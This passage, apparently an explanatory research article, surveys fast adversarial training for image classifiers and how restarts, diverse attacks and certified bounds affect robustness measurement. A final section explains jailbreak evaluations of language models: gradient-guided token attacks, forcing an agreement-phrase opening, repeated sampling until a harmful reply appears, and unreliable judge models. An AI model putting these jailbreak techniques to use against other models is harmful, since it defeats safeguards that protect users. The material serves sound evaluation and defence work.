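*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead argues that random starts help a network recover after a collapse has begun. Training with random starts failed permanently after around 15,000 batches. Training without them, but with a few batches of PGD whenever a collapse began, went through several collapses and recovered each time. This again suggests that randomness isn't essential, provided that training sometimes includes an attack that works.

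### Remedies that use agreement between starts

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the input gradient at the clean image and at a random point in the budget. In the run that collapsed at epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. The direction FGSM computes at the clean image was then almost unrelated to the gradient elsewhere in the budget.

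Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for misalignment to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is a uniformly random change within the budget. The attack still starts at the clean image, and the random point is used only to measure a second gradient. Because the penalty depends on the angle between the two gradients, a network can't reduce it just by shrinking them. At ε = 16/255, GradAlign raised robust accuracy from zero to 28.9%, compared with 33.2% for ten-step PGD training. GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower because it requires differentiating an input gradient with respect to the parameters.

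GradAlign makes the loss closer to linear in the image, which should make different starts lead to the same attack, but it doesn't make the adversarial loss smooth in the parameters. For a linear classifier, the input gradients at all points in the budget are parallel, so their alignment is 1, yet under an L∞ budget the adversarial loss still has a kink wherever a weight is zero.

Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, change the attack instead of the network. Their MultiGrad method works as follows:

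1. Draw three random starts and compute the input gradient at each.
2. Keep the pixels for which all three gradients have the same sign, and leave the others unchanged.
3. Move the kept pixels by ε from the clean image in the agreed direction.

The filter misses some pixels because three random signs agree a quarter of the time. More starts would catch more of these pixels, but using two, four or five instead of three made no clear difference to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A simpler variant, ZeroGrad, starts from one random point and ignores the pixels with the smallest gradients (35% of all pixels on CIFAR-10).

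For ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Golgooni and colleagues report these accuracies under 50-step PGD, and these times for 30 epochs:

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 45.1% | 22.5 |
| ZeroGrad | 47.6% | 22.6 |
| MultiGrad | 47.9% | 43.9 |
| GradAlign | 47.6% | 87.9 |
| Two-step PGD | 48.4% | 33.8 |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 124.2 |

The results for ZeroGrad and MultiGrad come from only two seeds, and the other accuracies match those of Andriushchenko and Flammarion to the last digit, so differences of a few tenths mean little. Two-step PGD was faster and slightly more accurate than MultiGrad, although MultiGrad can compute its three gradients in parallel. Evidence for preferring either agreement method to two-step PGD has to come from larger budgets. At 16/255, two-step PGD averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 14 points, because some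 of its runs collapsed too. Adding GradAlign raised the average to 29.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

Leaving pixels unchanged also makes the perturbation smaller, so Golgooni and colleagues checked whether size alone explained the gain. Late in training, the average change per pixel was 6.1/255 for MultiGrad and 5.95/255 for FGSM with a random start and a step of ε. FGSM reached only 45.4%, so smaller perturbations alone don't explain MultiGrad's gain. The averages also imply that MultiGrad left roughly a tenth of the pixels unchanged near the start of training and nearly a quarter by epoch 52, so disagreement between starts can grow without a collapse.

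### Stronger noise and better starts

Noise-FGSM (N-FGSM) trains on larger perturbations instead of shortening the attack. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) add uniform noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, take an FGSM step of ε from the noisy image, and don't clip the result. A pixel can therefore change by as much as 3ε. If the noise and the gradient sign are independent, the root-mean-square change is 1.53ε, compared with 0.89ε for the random start of Wong and colleagues.

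Clipping can undo the FGSM step. If the noise moves a pixel by 1.5ε and FGSM adds another ε, clipping brings the total back to ε, the same as clipping the noise alone. Without clipping, the FGSM step always has its full effect, but the resulting image may lie outside the budget, so its loss is no longer a lower bound on the adversarial loss.

In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign with about a third of the computation, and it avoided collapse at budgets where random starts within the budget failed. This is strong evidence against the idea that random starts work mainly by making attacks shorter. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the noise smooths the loss around each image, and their plots of the loss after training look similar for N-FGSM and GradAlign.

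Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned the class scores instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then removed the alignment penalty and kept only the noise on the image, and this was enough to prevent the collapse.

Other methods choose a start to suit the particular image. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* points out that two-step PGD is FGSM with an FGSM attack as its starting point, and proposes starts that need less computation because they use information from earlier in training. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes two related methods. FGSM-MEP uses attacks from earlier epochs to guide the new start, and FGSM-SDI learns how to choose one. If the parameters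 have changed little since the last epoch, reusing an attack starts the search closer to a strong attack and so reduces the search's bias.

However, a better start requires extra computation or memory. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) finds that starts chosen for each image produce more robust networks than random starts do, but it still uses a random start of ε/2 or −ε/2 per pixel. With a suitable step size, this gave comparable robustness with fewer training resources.

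### Disagreement along a single attack

Comparing several starts isn't the only way to see that input gradients disagree. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, look for sign changes along one attack that begins at the clean image. At each step, the Frank–Wolfe attack finds the corner that FGSM would choose from the current point, and moves part of the way there:

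$$\delta\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,\delta+\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big)$$

The first step has γ = 1 and goes all the way to the FGSM corner. The final attack is a weighted average of the corners chosen along the way, so a pixel whose gradient changes sign ends up inside the budget instead of at its edge. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts measure this by the distortion, the L2 length of the attack divided by the greatest possible length, ε√n for n pixel values. If a fraction q of the signs change between the first and second steps, the distortion after two steps is

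$$\sqrt{1-4q\gamma(1-\gamma)}$$

With γ = 2/3 in the second step, it is 0.95 when 10% of the signs change and 0.86 when 30% do.

During FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, distortion and PGD accuracy fell together when the network collapsed. A two-step attack was enough to show this, although it fooled the network on only 16% of images. More than 30% of the signs changed between the two steps in collapsed networks, while as few as 10% did in more robust ones. Low distortion can therefore indicate a collapse even when the attack used to measure it causes few errors.

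Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also prove that if distortion is high, a few attack steps give nearly the same parameter gradient as many, provided the gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The bound is loose, since at a distortion of 0.95 it allows a one-step and a ten-step attack to be 0.94ε√n apart. It also compares two attacks from the same starting point, so it doesn't limit the bias from missing a higher peak of the loss elsewhere.

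One training method uses distortion to set the number of attack steps. If a two-step attack on the first few batches of an epoch has low distortion, the method adds two steps, and if distortion is high, it halves the number. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this method reached 45.1% accuracy under AutoAttack after 16.9 minutes of training, compared with 45.4% after 49.8 minutes for ten-step PGD training.

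### Cause or symptom?

The PGD runs of Mądry and colleagues ended far apart even on robust networks, so disagreement between finished attacks is not harmful in itself. In catastrophic overfitting, however, the gradients differ so much that a single step no longer finds a high loss.

Golgooni and colleagues think that pixels with fragile gradient signs cause the collapse. When a small change in the weights reverses many signs, the attack changes abruptly and, they argue, the next weight update becomes very large. They observed unusually large changes in both the weights and the attacks in the epoch of the collapse, but this doesn't show which came first. Their derivation is also doubtful. They differentiate through the sign function and require the result to be zero at a minimum, but training holds the attack fixed, and a function that jumps can have a minimum where no derivative exists. De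 Jorge and colleagues report that MultiGrad, which removes those fragile pixels, doesn't prevent the collapse in every setting.

Changing the alignment directly gives better evidence that it plays a causal role. FGSM training with the GradAlign penalty avoided the collapse even at ε = 32/255, although at 16/255 some or all runs failed when the penalty was too small. In a network with a single layer of four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the problem to one filter that had become an edge detector and amplified small noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. They could not find such filters in deep networks.

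N-FGSM and occasional PGD batches both succeed without explicitly enforcing agreement, so training doesn't require that. There could still be a feedback loop in which misaligned gradients weaken FGSM, and training on the weakened attack then favors further misalignment. Disagreement would then contribute to the collapse as well as being a sign of it, but this doesn't explain what starts the loop. Measuring alignment and PGD accuracy after every batch would show which falls first. A more direct test would be to add a noise-amplifying filter to a healthy network partway through FGSM training and see whether a collapse follows.

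## What repeated attacks show about robustness

After training, the parameters are fixed, so the attack's random start affects only the evaluator's measurement. An extra run can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it. How far it falls depends on how hard each image is to attack, which an evaluator can't tell from the accuracy of a single run.

### How accuracy falls as runs accumulate

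Let p be the chance that one run from a random start makes the model misclassify a given image. If the starts are independent, all K runs fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and the image then counts as robust. The expected measured accuracy over N images is the average of these probabilities:

$$\text{expected accuracy after }K\text{ runs}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^K$$

Suppose that 50 out of 100 images have p = 0, 30 have p = 0.5 and 20 have p = 0.01. The table shows how many images of each kind we expect to withstand every run:

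| Runs per image | Left with p = 0 | Left with p = 0.5 | Left with p = 0.01 | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 15.0 | 19.8 | 84.8% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 68.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 57.3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0% |

Ten runs break nearly all the images that a single run has a p = 0.5 chance of breaking. The curve then looks almost flat because an eleventh run lowers the accuracy by only 0.2 points, but the accuracy would fall another 18 points with enough runs. An evaluator who stops when another run makes no visible difference would therefore stop far too early. An image with p = 0.01 needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of being broken.

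We can't predict this decline from the result of one run. If every image had p = 0.152, a single run would also give 84.8%, but ten runs would give 19.2%.

Agreement between repeated evaluations is no better a guide. If we evaluate the model twice on 10,000 images in the same proportions, with one random start per image each time, the two accuracies will typically differ by about 0.3 points, yet both will be about 35 points too high. The evaluations disagree on roughly 1,540 individual images, but these differences nearly cancel in the totals. Comparing the results image by image would reveal the images with p = 0.5, but few of those with p = 0.01, because both runs fail on 98% of them.

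The value of p depends on the attack as well as on the model and the image. If a model is so confident that its input gradient vanishes, PGD on cross-entropy may fail from every start, so that p = 0 even though adversarial examples exist. The 50% in the last row is therefore the limit for one attack, and the true robust accuracy could be lower.

### Average, lowest run and worst case

Evaluators can combine several runs by averaging their accuracies, by reporting the run with the lowest accuracy, or by counting an image as robust only if it withstood every run. For the 10,000 images above, we would expect these results:

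| Runs | Average over runs | Lowest single run | Worst case for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| 10 | 84.8% | 84.4% | 68.1% |
| 100 | 84.8% | 84.1% | 57.3% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 83.9% | 50.0% |

The average accuracy over repeated attacks estimates the accuracy against an attacker who gets one try from a random start. More runs make this estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to the robust accuracy. Taking the worst result for each image does give a closer estimate as runs are added, because the attacker can then use a different run for each image, as the definition of robust accuracy allows.

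The lowest single-run result depends on how many runs and images the evaluator used, so it has no fixed meaning. With only 100 images, chance differences between runs are ten times as large, and the lowest of ten runs would be about 80.5%. Using only the lowest run also discards most of the results. An image still counts as robust if that run failed to break it, even if the other nine runs succeeded.

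A standard deviation over runs measures how repeatable a result is, but not how far it is from the true value. The choice of test images adds a separate uncertainty that restarts can't reduce. At 50% accuracy on 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval extends about one percentage point either way.

### A defence that failed under restarts

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training a model to give similar logits (class scores) to pairs of images. They reported that pairing each image with its attacked version raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. Two versions of the method take less computation and need no attacks during training. Clean logit pairing pairs unaltered images, and logit squeezing keeps the logits small.

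To test these claims, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked MNIST networks on 1,000 test images with an L∞ budget of 0.3. They compared the usual PGD settings, 40 steps of 0.01, with settings that they found by trying many step sizes and numbers of steps. The tuned attack used 200 steps of about 0.2:

| Training method | Usual PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, 10,000 starts |
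|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Restarts account for only about half of the collapse in logit squeezing's accuracy. Tuning the attack lowered the accuracy by 31.6 points, and restarts lowered it by another 34.0. If Mosbach and colleagues had used only one start, they would still have measured 39% accuracy.

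More restarts also reversed a ranking. With a single start, adding logit pairing to adversarial training appeared to raise accuracy by about one point, but after 10,000 starts the combined method was 2.3 points worse than adversarial training alone. With 1,000 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so the reversal is weak evidence that logit pairing does harm and stronger evidence that the original gain was not real.

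For some images, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss that each of the 10,000 runs reached. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss above 2.30 guarantees a misclassification. On some images, only runs from well-placed starting points exceeded that value, so p was small. Their plots of the loss around an image show many local maxima for the logit-pairing models, so logit pairing had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

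The pattern also appeared on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The attacks there had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. A network that Kannan and colleagues had released was 31.8% accurate under the usual attack, 10.0% under a tuned one, and 3.6% with 100 restarts.

### Why variety can beat more restarts

Restarts are inefficient for breaking images with a small p. If another kind of attack has a much larger p on the same image, a few runs of it can replace hundreds of restarts. Suppose a second attack has p = 0.5 on ten of the 20 hard images in our example and otherwise performs like the first. Five runs of each attack would lower the measured accuracy to 59.4%. Ten runs of the first attack alone would lower it only to 68.1%, and reaching 59.4% would take about 75 runs.

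Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, give a simple example of how changing the loss can make repeated attacks more reliable. A linear classifier has one input and three classes, and only one of the two wrong classes can overtake the correct class within the perturbation budget. The usual attack raises the score of whichever wrong class currently scores higher. From half the starting points, this is the class that can't overtake the correct one, so at least one of two random starts succeeds only 75% of the time. Their method, MultiTargeted, runs a separate search for each wrong class, so one of its two searches always succeeds in this example.

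The example also suggests why restarts can become less useful as models improve. Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes and considered the inputs that an attacker could cause to be misclassified. Two random starts always found a misclassification when both wrong classes could win, but only 92.4% of the time when just one could. A good classifier leaves few wrong classes that can win, and a random start may lead the search towards one that can't.

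Gowal and colleagues prove that one search per wrong class always finds an optimal attack on a linear model with a convex budget, such as L2 or L∞. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, but some are nearly linear within the budget. On four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, MultiTargeted with one start per class beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts.

MultiTargeted lost its advantage on MNIST. PGD with 1,800 restarts lowered the accuracy of a public network from Mądry's group to 88.21%, while MultiTargeted lowered it to 88.43% with the same number of gradients. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the network being far from linear, which leaves many local maxima in the search for each class. When they counted an image as correct only if it withstood all their attacks, accuracy was 88.18%. Whether more starts or more losses work better depends on the model, so evaluators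 have reason to try both.

Changing the starting points can also help. Tashiro and colleagues tested output diversified initialisation (ODI), their method of spreading out the starts, on published CIFAR-10 defences, using all 10,000 test images and ε = 8/255:

| Defence | PGD, one start | PGD, 20 uniform starts | PGD, 20 ODI starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised adversarial training | 62.6% | 61.9% | 57.4% |
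| Robust self-training | 61.2% | 60.8% | 59.9% |
| Feature scattering | 59.7% | 56.5% | 39.5% |

Uniform restarts lowered the first two accuracies by less than a point, which might have looked like convergence. ODI then lowered all three and put robust self-training ahead of unsupervised adversarial training. For the other three defences, ODI gave accuracies 2.0 to 2.3 points lower than uniform restarts did, but on an MNIST network from Mądry's group its advantage was only 0.25 points.

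### AutoAttack and scores of any size

AutoAttack takes variety further by combining four attacks that search in different ways. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count an image as robust only if all four fail on it. The attacks are:

- APGD on cross-entropy, which adjusts its own step size
- APGD on a margin-like loss, with a separate search for each of nine wrong classes
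- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

The second attack uses a version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Let z_y be the score of the correct class, and let z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ be the highest and third-highest scores. The basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

If the scores are 10 for the correct class and 8 and 4 for the others, DLR is −2/6, or −0.33. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes neither the prediction nor DLR, but it makes the model so confident that the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes. Cross-entropy attacks can therefore fail on a model just because its scores are large.

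This happened with a published CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.3% of clean images correctly. Cross-entropy APGD left its accuracy at 79.7%, while the DLR attack lowered it to 41.2%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before running ordinary PGD also exposed much of the weakness.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The original evaluation of the remaining model used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and its result differed from AutoAttack's by only 0.03 points. Many restarts can therefore produce an accurate figure, but AutoAttack reached nearly the same one with much less computation.

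No single attack in the set was reliable. On at least one model, cross-entropy APGD left accuracy 89 points higher than the strongest of the four attacks did. The corresponding gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for the DLR attack. On one CIFAR-10 model, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack lowered accuracy to 20.4% and the four together lowered it to 18.5%. The 1.9-point difference comes from images that Square Attack missed and another attack broke.

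Other work supports varying the loss. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switches between losses during a single PGD run. Alternating cross-entropy with a margin loss or with DLR lowered measured accuracy by an average of 1.05 or 1.39 points, compared with using one loss throughout. Robey and colleagues report that their BETA attack, which also searches separately for each wrong class, matches AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

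Agreement between different attacks is better evidence of robustness than agreement between runs of one attack with different seeds. MultiTargeted and AutoAttack, which different groups designed, measured robust accuracies of 53.07% and 53.08% for the public TRADES network. Both include a separate search for each class, so they may fail on the same images, but AutoAttack's other searches would also have had to fail on those images.

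### What certified bounds add

A certificate for an image is a proof that no allowed change can cause a misclassification. The share of images with a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the share still classified correctly under an attack is an upper bound. The gap between the two bounds is the remaining uncertainty.

For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison, certified accuracy was 93.32% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. The true robust accuracy lies between these values, which leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. The original paper had reported 96.38% under its own attack, which was between 2.4 and 3.1 points too high. No number of restarts could have established the lower limit, because even if 1,000 runs fail on an image, the chance that a run succeeds may be zero or merely well below one in a thousand.

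The two bounds are rarely so close. Mosbach and colleagues explain that certificates usually cover too few images to be useful unless the model is trained to increase that number. Such training changes the model and may interfere with the defence the evaluator wanted to test. In 2018 these methods did not yet scale to ImageNet. Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that, on CIFAR-10 with large budgets, models with certificates were still less robust than adversarially trained ones, even when robustness was measured by attacks.

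### What an image evaluation should report

According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench covered more than 120 defences and listed two accuracy figures for each. One is accuracy under AutoAttack, which makes defences comparable because every model is tested the same way. The other is the best known accuracy, meaning the lowest available, which can come from an attack designed for that particular defence.

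Individual papers often use far fewer runs. Durgule's 2026 study and *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) both used three runs per image, which would give 73.2% in our example of 100 images. The ImageNet results of Doldo and colleagues support a test that takes less compute for those models, but not for models in general.

A useful report gives the worst case for each image and lists the attacks, losses, step settings and numbers of starts that produced it. A curve of accuracy against the number of runs helps readers see whether the search was still finding mistakes, although a flat curve proves little. If the evaluator repeats the whole procedure, the report should give the spread between repetitions as well as the worst case. It should give the sampling error from the choice of images separately from both.

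### Attacks on text

Safety evaluations of language models usually test whether an attacker can make a model comply with a harmful request that it should refuse. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attacker succeeds, so a higher rate means a less robust model.

An attacker can add 0.01 to a pixel but not to a word, so attacks on language models have to choose among separate pieces of text, called tokens. The input gradient is only a guide to which replacement might help, so the search takes a lot of computation. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) estimate that one widely used gradient-guided attack, at its default settings, takes 256,000 forward passes through the model for each request. Repeating such an attack from thousands of starting points, as Mosbach and colleagues did with attacks on MNIST images, is hardly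 practical.

Some methods search among the numerical vectors that represent tokens instead, where they can use PGD. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* notes that the changes they find may not correspond to any real text. The paper's film-review experiments also show that results can be repeatable but wrong. When the researchers made an ordinarily trained classifier extremely confident just by rescaling its scores, its measured accuracy under the four attacks rose from 18–31% to 38–66%. The stated spread of each result was less than two percentage points, so an evaluator who repeated the test could have mistaken the change for a real improvement.

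Results for language models also depend on the text around the request. Before a conversation reaches the model, a program inserts it into a template and often adds a system message with general instructions. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under several reasonable setups:

| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Template recommended by Meta, the model's developer | 77% |
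| Default template of a common software library | 85% |
| Meta's template, with the model's numbers stored in 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Removing the system message changes how the model behaves, so the 47% and 77% success rates may both be correct, one with the message and one without it. But some implementation details only make the search worse. Mishandling an invisible space token cut the success rate against another model by 28%, because the attack optimized for a reply that began in the wrong position.

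The attacker's goal can also bias the comparison. Many attacks push the model to begin its reply with a fixed phrase of agreement. A model that tends to agree using different words is harder to push towards that phrase, so it looks more robust than it is. As with cross-entropy on images, an attack can also reach this goal and still fail, because the model may begin by agreeing and then refuse.

### Sampled replies

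A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it can refuse a prompt one time and comply with it the next. Beyer and colleagues report that most robustness tests avoid this variation by always taking the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. This makes the test repeatable but misses harmful replies that ordinary users could receive.

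The restart formula also applies to sampled replies, with p as the chance that one reply is harmful. A prompt with p = 0.01 may always produce a refusal under greedy decoding, but the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63% among 100 sampled replies and nearly 100% among 1,000. Beyer and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Hughes and colleagues in which sampling more replies to a fixed prompt steadily raised the success rate, even against leading models.

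With images, more runs bring the measured accuracy closer to a fixed value, but with sampled replies, more attempts may make the attack succeed on every prompt. If the model gives every token a nonzero probability, every possible reply can occur, and enough samples will eventually include a harmful one. The share of prompts that produce at least one harmful reply therefore means little without the number of samples per prompt. The fraction of samples that are harmful is also useful, because it estimates how often a person who sends a prompt once will get a harmful reply.

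Image classifiers with random components raise the same problem. If such a classifier mislabels an image 1% of the time whatever the attacker does, taking the worst result of 100 tries will count the attack as successful 63% of the time. For these models, Croce and Hein ran each attack five times and chose, for each image, the attack that did best on average. They also averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step so that no single random draw determined the direction of the search.

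One attack may use all its compute on a single prompt and test it once, while another tries thousands of variations that each take little compute. Beyer and colleagues recommend labelling these as single-trial and many-trial results, and comparing attacks either at the same total compute or at the same success rate.

Repeated samples also can't make up for a small set of prompts. Common safety datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on new prompts of the same kind is 41.7% to 58.3%. Sampling each of the 150 prompts another thousand times would barely narrow that interval.

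### Unreliable judges

Checking whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded only requires comparing two labels. When the attack targets a language model, evaluators have to decide whether the reply is harmful, and they usually leave this to another language model, called a judge. Repeated sampling is misleading if the judge sometimes flags harmless replies, because every extra sample is another chance for a false alarm.

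Suppose that a judge flags 0.1% of harmless replies and misses 24% of harmful ones. The table shows the chance of at least one harmful reply to a prompt, followed by the chance that the judge flags at least one:

| Samples | Model never gives a harmful reply | Model gives one 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% true, 0.1% flagged | 1% true, 0.9% flagged |
| 100 | 0% true, 9.5% flagged | 63% true, 58% flagged |
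| 1,000 | 0% true, 63% flagged | 100% true, 100% flagged |

After 1,000 samples, false alarms would make a model that never complied appear to fail on most prompts. With images, a failed search can only make a model look more robust than it is. Here, missing harmful replies also makes the model look more robust, but false alarms make it look less robust, so the measured rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true rate.

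A real judge's miss rate can also change with the replies it grades. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the replies could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Disagreement between judges also varies with the attack and the model. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million replies and found gaps of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. Gaps that large could reverse the ranking of two defences.

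*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Changing the threshold for flagging a reply didn't help much.

The title's claim needs a qualification. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, because most of the rest were plain refusals. The four judges were therefore tested without the easy cases, and their accuracy on all replies would probably be much higher. Because of this selection, the study also can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed. It does show that once one judge has flagged a reply as harmful, a second judge's verdict adds little information about whether it really is.

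It is unclear how many of those alarms were false. The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies but gives the percentages the other way round, as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. If the counts are right, only 22% of the flagged replies were harmful. The paper's statement that labels became rarer as severity increased fits the counts better than the percentages.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms by multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved the attack that relied most on repeated sampling from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction suits an evaluation that stops at the first flagged reply. If an attack collects several flagged replies, the chance that at least one is harmful is greater. If the precision is 22% and the judge's errors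 are independent, that chance is 71% for five flagged replies and 92% for ten.

But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request may misclassify the others in the same way. Different judges can also make the same mistakes. For some requests, they agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. On replies that all the other judges had misclassified, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. The judges' average scores also did not clearly match human ratings.

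Beyer and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new attack or defence should check about 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. This would reveal a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time, but probably not one that flags 0.1% of harmless replies, since that judge would flag none of 100 harmless replies 90% of the time. For attacks with many trials, they also recommend screening the replies by hand for false positives. Reading the flagged replies is a better use of that effort, because a claimed success is real if at least one of them is harmful.
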